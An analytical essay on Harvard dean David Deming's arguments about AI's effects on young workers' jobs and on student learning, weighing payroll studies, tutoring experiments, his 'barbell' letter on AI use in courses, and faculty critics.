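Deming told Harvard's incoming freshmen in a convocation speech that large companies were hiring less and that there was a decent chance a student's dream job at a steady firm would one day disappear (Church and Srivastava, *At Harvard Convocation, College Dean David Deming Tells Freshmen to Prepare*). But disruption also leaves room for new firms, and he thought the audience might well include "some of the founders of the top 10 companies in 2050." He predicted that AI would make a liberal arts education more valuable because it teaches people to adapt.

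Deming bases his case for adaptability on a distinction between specific and general skills. In the Kenan Institute's *Q&A with David Deming*, he says that employers should pay to teach skills that only they need, such as operating a certain machine. Schools should teach skills that are useful everywhere, because those keep their value when a firm closes, moves or changes its technology. Young people also have less invested in the old way of doing things, though whether that outweighs their lack of experience is an empirical question.

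The claim is about who gains from upheaval, so it could be true even if others lose heavily. A Harvard freshman who wants to start a company is in a different position from a typical graduate looking for a first job, which is where the evidence of harm is strongest.

### Young workers in the payroll data

That evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study that first appeared in August 2025, shortly before Deming's post. The economists use records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

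The August 2026 version's findings on overall employment are consistent with Deming's view. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The authors see no sign of economy-wide displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising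 in occupations where people mainly use AI to help them do the tasks themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The exposure scores they use only partly match how workers use AI, though other measures give similar results. But exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the gap, but how much is unknown.

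The gap also shrinks when the economists account for the education levels of different occupations. Something else may be hurting jobs that require a degree, or AI itself may be hurting them. The economists suggest that AI substitutes best for codified knowledge, which is the core of formal education, and complements what people learn through experience. If so, AI weakens the main advantage of the young graduates Deming expects to do well. His advice to adapt or start a company might still be good, but they would face a worse job market.

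Research from Denmark looks more favorable to his view. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers' chatbot use to government records and found no effect on earnings or hours. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone. The result can also fit with the American one, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without changing its current staff's pay or hours.

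### The skills he expects to gain value

In a 2017 paper, Deming argued that demand for social skills was growing because complex work requires people to coordinate, and machines could not easily take over that coordination.

Deming explains teamwork through comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties gain by specializing in what each does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 20 reports or check 10 contracts, while a person can write one report or check two contracts. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to check a contract it could write two reports, while the person could write only half of one. The pair therefore produces more if the person checks contracts. Deming calls such an exchange "task trade."

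In the same interview he describes AI as a teammate that is "good at everything but truly expert in nothing," so he thinks people should be expert in something and know their own weaknesses well enough to let AI cover them. In his April 2025 post "AI-human teams and the future of work," he similarly predicts that the rewards will go to people who combine deep expertise with the social awareness to recognize their limits.

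The closest experimental evidence from Deming himself is in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025). In the experiment, 249 people led teams of three followers through puzzles such as working out why a machine had broken down. Each member held some clues that nobody else had, and followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the clues and divide 100 points among five possible answers. Every leader worked with six human teams and six teams of AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half the leaders started with the human teams and the rest with the AI teams.

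Because the researchers assigned leaders to human teams at random, a leader whose teams kept doing well probably deserved the credit. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 percent of the problems, compared with 10 percent for those one standard deviation below. People who led humans well also tended to lead AI well. The correlation between their scores with humans and with AI was 0.81 after correcting for measurement noise, and 0.69 after also accounting for skills such as typing speed, reasoning and solving the puzzles alone. Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but did not write more words overall.

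Social skill seems to carry over to directing AI, at least in this setting. Skill at reading emotions predicted success with both human and AI teams, though slightly less with AI. A positive tone clearly helped only with human teams. There is less evidence that knowing one's limits helps. Leaders who judged their own performance accurately did better, but the correlation was only 0.21 with human teams and 0.16 with AI teams, and the AI result could easily be due to chance. Overconfident people were also more eager to lead.

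Weidmann and colleagues designed the experiment to find out whether AI agents could replace human followers in a leadership test, which cut the cost per participant from $114 to $23. The agents received much the same instructions as people did and held only a few clues each, whereas an office worker's AI assistant often knows more about the subject than the worker does. The experiment therefore can't show whether deep expertise helps people work with AI. The researchers have also yet to link scores on the test to success in real jobs.

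### If AI can do nearly everything

In every precedent Deming uses, a machine took over some kinds of work and left others for people to move into. AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some forecasters expect AI to outdo experts at nearly all tasks within a few years, which no past technology did. Displaced farmhands could go to factories, but if AI can also do the new jobs, displaced office workers may have nowhere comparable to go. Comparative advantage would not necessarily protect their wages. The person who checks contracts in the example keeps the job only while AI time is scarce, because an employer who can cheaply run a second copy of the system will have it check the contracts too. The change could also be sudden. According to a passage quoted by Conffab, a site for conference talks, engines improved steadily for two centuries, yet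 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. On this view, today's healthy employment figures are little reassurance, and Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Boles that they have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years.

Elmendorf's view falls between the two. He expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades, but he also expects most of the people affected to find new work. In one scenario he studied with two coauthors, about 3 million Americans, or 2 percent of the labor force, are out of work because of AI at any given time.

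In the Kenan interview, Deming said he did not think AI would be better than people at everything. But he already rated it well above the human average at almost anything done on a laptop, and his examples of what it couldn't do were physical, such as flying out to close a deal with a handshake. His optimism about office work therefore depends on experts who are well above average and on work done in person.

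By September 2026 Deming had become less confident about expertise. According to Huxiu's *哈佛院长：AI正在拆掉大学的第二道护城河* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, he told that year's freshmen that AI and other technologies would in the long run turn specialized expertise into a commodity. His 2024 paper had predicted this for certain tasks, such as writing business plans, but his April 2025 post still said the market would reward deep expertise. The 2025 and 2026 statements can both be right if the reward lasts for some years and then fades. A student choosing a specialty would need to know how long it will last, which can't be determined from the history of steam and tractors.

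## What Deming says about AI and learning

Deming thinks generative AI could either help students learn or hinder them. He explains why in *Using generative AI to learn is like Odysseus untying himself from the mast*, a January 2026 essay in *Forked Lightning*. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song draws sailors to their deaths, so Odysseus has himself tied to the mast, where he can listen but can't steer toward them. Deming points out that Homer's Sirens tempt Odysseus with knowledge, not with their bodies. They promise wisdom without effort, which a chatbot also seems to offer students doing homework.

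Deming argues that students learn more when teaching fits their level, and that generative AI can respond to each student differently. But students can also ask a chatbot for the finished answer, and nothing in the software makes them do the work themselves. He therefore thinks AI's effect on learning depends mostly on whether something stops students from using it to avoid thinking for themselves.

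### The evidence for tailored teaching

A teacher with a large class has to teach at a middle level, which leaves some students lost and others bored. Deming cites an experiment with 120 schools in Kenya. Half the schools assigned students to classes at random, and the other half grouped them by their scores on an initial test. Students in the schools that grouped by score did better, including the low scorers, because teachers could teach closer to each student's level.

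His main evidence is a study of Mindspark, a program that tests what a student knows and chooses material to fill the gaps. In *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017) used a lottery to give middle-school students in urban India vouchers for after-school sessions with the program. Deming discloses that Ganimian is his former student. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.36 standard deviations higher in math than losers, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. Deming quotes 0.59, the researchers' estimate for a student who attends for 90 days, which is more than the average winner attended.

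Muralidharan and Singh, in *Adapting for scale*, later built Mindspark into the timetable of public schools and tested it on a sample more than 20 times as large. After 18 months, students with the program were 0.22 standard deviations ahead in math and 0.20 ahead in Hindi. Deming calls these effects a bit less than half the original size "but still massive". The math effect was more than half of the original 0.36 for all lottery winners, but it took four times as long to appear. The slower gains may partly reflect how much students used the program, since J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that learning improved with time on the platform.

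Mindspark is older than ChatGPT and much more limited. It chooses the exercises, and students can't have it write an essay or chat about football instead. The trials are good evidence that tailoring works, but they don't show how students would handle the temptation Deming worries about.

### What students can do once the AI is gone

Deming cites an experiment in a Turkish high school in fall 2023, when GPT-4 was among the best models available. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* how students came to use GPT-4 as a "crutch". Nearly 1,000 students took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. They had an ordinary math lesson, then a practice session, then an exam without help.

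Only the practice session differed between groups. The control group had its course books and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and had teachers' notes on each problem's solution and common mistakes. The percentages in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the other results come from Deming's essay.

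| Compared with the control group | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score without AI | 17% lower | No better |
| Students' view of how they did | About the same | Much better |

GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better than the control group on a later exam. Students in both AI groups also overestimated how well they had done, so they had little reason to change their habits.

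Deming's other main example involves adults. In a 2024 study, Boston Consulting Group had nearly a thousand management consultants write Python code and do advanced data science, and gave half of them ChatGPT, which then ran on models of the GPT-4 generation. Those with ChatGPT came close to the standard of the firm's own data scientists. But in a later survey without ChatGPT, they answered data science questions no better than the control group. Deming compares the tool to an exoskeleton, a powered suit that makes people strong only while they wear it. Unlike the Turkish students, the consultants ended up no worse than the control group, and they had done work they could not otherwise have done. That may be enough for an employer, but it does not help a school that wants its students to learn data science.

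In a footnote, Deming considers the objection that GPT-4 was not good enough, but he doesn't find it persuasive because GPT Tutor had the correct answers in advance and still did not improve exam scores. GPT Base did make many mistakes. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that it gave the correct answer only 51 percent of the time and that students copied its mistakes. Today's models rarely fail at high school math.

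His reply is only partly convincing. It shows that accurate help during practice need not lead to learning. But GPT Tutor was more accurate than GPT Base and also held back answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the 17 percent loss came from wrong answers and how much from students not thinking. A more accurate GPT Base might do less harm. Deming's claim that the tutor was about as helpful as it could possibly be also seems too strong. Its notes covered the problems, whereas Mindspark adjusts to gaps in what each student knows, and Deming himself says that this adjustment is what makes tutoring work.

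Wider reviews are more favorable to AI than the studies Deming chose. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* (2025) combines 29 experiments and quasi-experiments and finds an average gain of 0.61 standard deviations. The gain was 0.86 among students who were good at managing their own learning and 0.28 among those who were not. That gap fits the Odysseus story well, although even the weaker group gained. Deming's claim is about what students can do after using AI, so this average counts against him only to the extent that they took their tests without it.

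*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) finds no significant difference between studies that used different versions of the models. This gives Deming's footnote some support, but the paper compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which are both now old.

Deming ends the essay with a hopeful example, a tutoring program that offers AI help only after the student has submitted a solution. The study behind it found that AI can improve long-run learning if students do the work themselves first. He isn't sure this is the right approach but calls it a good start.

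### His earlier case against lectures

Deming had doubts about college teaching before he wrote about the Sirens. In the post *Generative AI is a Black Mirror for Educators*, he looks back at a popular lecture course on inequality he taught to 120 students at the Kennedy School. One of his take-home exams asked whether a 70 percent top tax rate would bring inequality back to its 1979 level. He had been proud of the question, but he realized that ChatGPT could earn an A on it, either now or soon. He wondered whether his students had understood the material or had only learned to recombine what he told them.

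He concludes that lectures are a poor way to learn, and that teachers should grade students on what they can do in front of others. He cites a review of 225 studies of science and math courses, in which students who solved problems in groups or gave each other feedback were about 35 percent less likely to fail than students in lecture courses and scored about half a letter grade higher. Another study found that students taught this way felt more confused even though they learned more, whereas the Turkish students thought they had been helped when they hadn't.

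In the post, Deming says supervised exams resist cheating because students perform on the spot, but he calls timed exams a very poor approximation of real work. He would rather replace take-home essays with presentations and long projects. One reader asked how a presentation is AI-proof unless students have to come up with arguments on the spot. It's a fair question, since a student can rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote.

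### The "barbell" letter

As dean, Deming had to apply these ideas to a whole college. In April 2026 he said that AI blurs what counts as cheating, which makes policy hard to write, according to an extract in UCLA Faculty Association's *Will Harvard Continue to Lead the Charge?* (2026). The Honor Council, which handles cheating cases, takes up only those with clear evidence, and he acknowledged that it misses many cases.

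On September 2, the first day of classes, he sent Harvard College students a letter, *Starting a New Year Together*, proposing a "barbell" approach to AI. Teachers would encourage AI where it deepens learning and make assessments of mastery AI-proof, through in-person quizzes and three-hour exams with pen and paper, with little in between. Deming writes that take-home exams and problem sets can no longer measure mastery, and that unenforceable bans leave honest students afraid of falling behind classmates who cheat. He returns to Odysseus and says that colleges must build restraints into examinations.

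For papers and projects, which don't fit into a three-hour exam, Deming would "modestly suggest AI acceptance, or even encouragement." He wants professors to stop trying to detect AI because detection damages trust. Students might instead show what they know in a presentation or an oral defense. The letter linked to a blog post by Kyle Saunders, a political scientist at Colorado State University. Urundul and Binyamin (2026), in *This Year I Believe We Must Act*, explain that Saunders encourages AI in papers rather than merely allowing it, so that students needn't worry that a professor will look down on permitted use. In return, students have to disclose how they used AI and answer for the result.

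Deming stressed that these were "thoughts, not statements of policy" and set a goal of advisory guidelines by the end of the academic year. In late September he told a student government meeting that he imagined a "set of menus," with advice both for professors who want to enforce a ban on AI and for those who want to use it. The Harvard Crimson's *Deming Says Harvard Must “Move Faster” on AI* (2026) reports that he expected the work to begin in the Education Policy Committee, a faculty body, and did not expect binding rules, though he said the decision was out of his hands. The latest accounts, from late September and early October, describe a process that has barely started.

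### The objections

The faculty was already turning against AI when the letter arrived. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard AI Debate Heats Up* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the 463 professors who answered the Crimson's annual survey said AI had hurt their courses, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Professors who feel strongly may be more likely to respond, but that was presumably also true the year before. Jacobs relays in *Let students use AI to write their papers, says Harvard dean* that only 27 percent of arts and humanities courses allow any AI use.

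In the best-known reply, *Artificial Education*, the historian Jill Lepore (2026) calls Deming's suggestion on writing courses "outrageous". She contrasts Harvard with an August report in which an MIT committee warned that many uses of AI "deprive students of the opportunity to learn" (MIT, 2026). Lepore adds that AI also replaces people. When a professor asks a chatbot instead of hiring an undergraduate assistant, the professor saves money and avoids meetings but loses a colleague, and the student loses an apprenticeship. She also doubts that the administration will let evidence or debate change its guidelines.

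Lepore and Deming agree on much of the evidence. She cites the same Turkish experiment he does, but leaves out the guarded tutor, which did no harm. She also overstates the contrast with MIT, whose report includes sample syllabus policies ranging from a strict ban to required use, similar to Deming's menus. In his letter, Deming puts as much weight on learning from other people as Lepore does. Her complaint is strongest on papers, because MIT's warning applies directly to them and Deming says little in the letter about how students will still learn to write.

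Another critic, Miller (2026), who teaches English at Harvard, objects in *Reboot AI* to treating a chatbot's essay as worth the same as "the slow, difficult work of reading and writing". On this view, a student's essay matters mainly because writing it forces the student to work out what they think. Anastasia Berg, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Urundul and Binyamin that without take-home work students lose hundreds or thousands of hours of this practice. Moving writing into class would also take time from lectures and discussion. Berg suspects that adults who use AI well can do so because they spent decades learning to think without it.

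Some students object to the Sirens metaphor. Shlomchik (2026), in *AI Is No Siren's Call*, notes that no sailor can resist the Sirens, whereas some students will avoid AI if a professor asks them to. For those students' sake, Shlomchik would keep the 20-page paper, add oral exams, and accept that some cheaters will get away with it. Belanger and Gladney (2026), in *AI Isn't the Problem. We Are*, argue that students misuse AI because nobody has cultivated their curiosity, so cheat-proof assignments address the wrong problem. Both points are compatible with Deming's. A college can try to make students curious without relying on curiosity to keep them from misusing AI when a deadline is close.

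### Whether the letter fits the essay

Deming's January essay is about learning, and his September letter is mostly about grading. A supervised exam shows whether a student has mastered the material, but most of the learning happens earlier, in the reading, problem sets and drafts, which is where the Turkish students let AI do their thinking. The letter bars AI from the exam and allows it for the paper, although Deming's own evidence gives more reason to worry about the paper.

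He has a reasonable defense, because a ban on AI in take-home papers doesn't hold students the way the ropes held Odysseus. In a survey last spring, more than a third of Harvard undergraduates said they had used AI in ways that broke course rules. If professors can't enforce a restraint, dropping it does less harm than the essay suggests, and it spares honest students a disadvantage. An oral defense could also restrain students, because those who expect questions have a reason to understand what they hand in.

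But the Turkish students also had an exam without AI ahead of them, and many still asked for the answers, perhaps because they misjudged how much they were learning. A Harvard grade may be a stronger incentive. None of the experiments Deming cites tested college papers, so it's possible that writing with AI teaches more than doing math with it, though the letter offers no evidence that it does. His essay had already described a better approach, in which students do their own work first and get AI's help afterwards. A professor could ask for a supervised outline or first draft and allow AI only for revision.

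Deming has since moved somewhat in that direction. At the September meeting, The Harvard Crimson reports, he predicted more writing at the College, with assignments broken into stages, check-ins, and oral exams to verify that the work is the student's own. The check-ins would cover drafting, which the letter left open. He admitted that this would be "resource intensive," and it would use faculty hours that Berg wants to protect.

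He also rejected a student's description of the letter as a call to embrace AI, saying, "I'm not encouraging AI use. I'm not discouraging it either." That is hard to reconcile with the letter, which supports "actively encouraging" AI where it deepens learning and suggests encouraging it in papers. He explained that a dean can't take a personal stand on something that is "happening whether I'm against it or for it."
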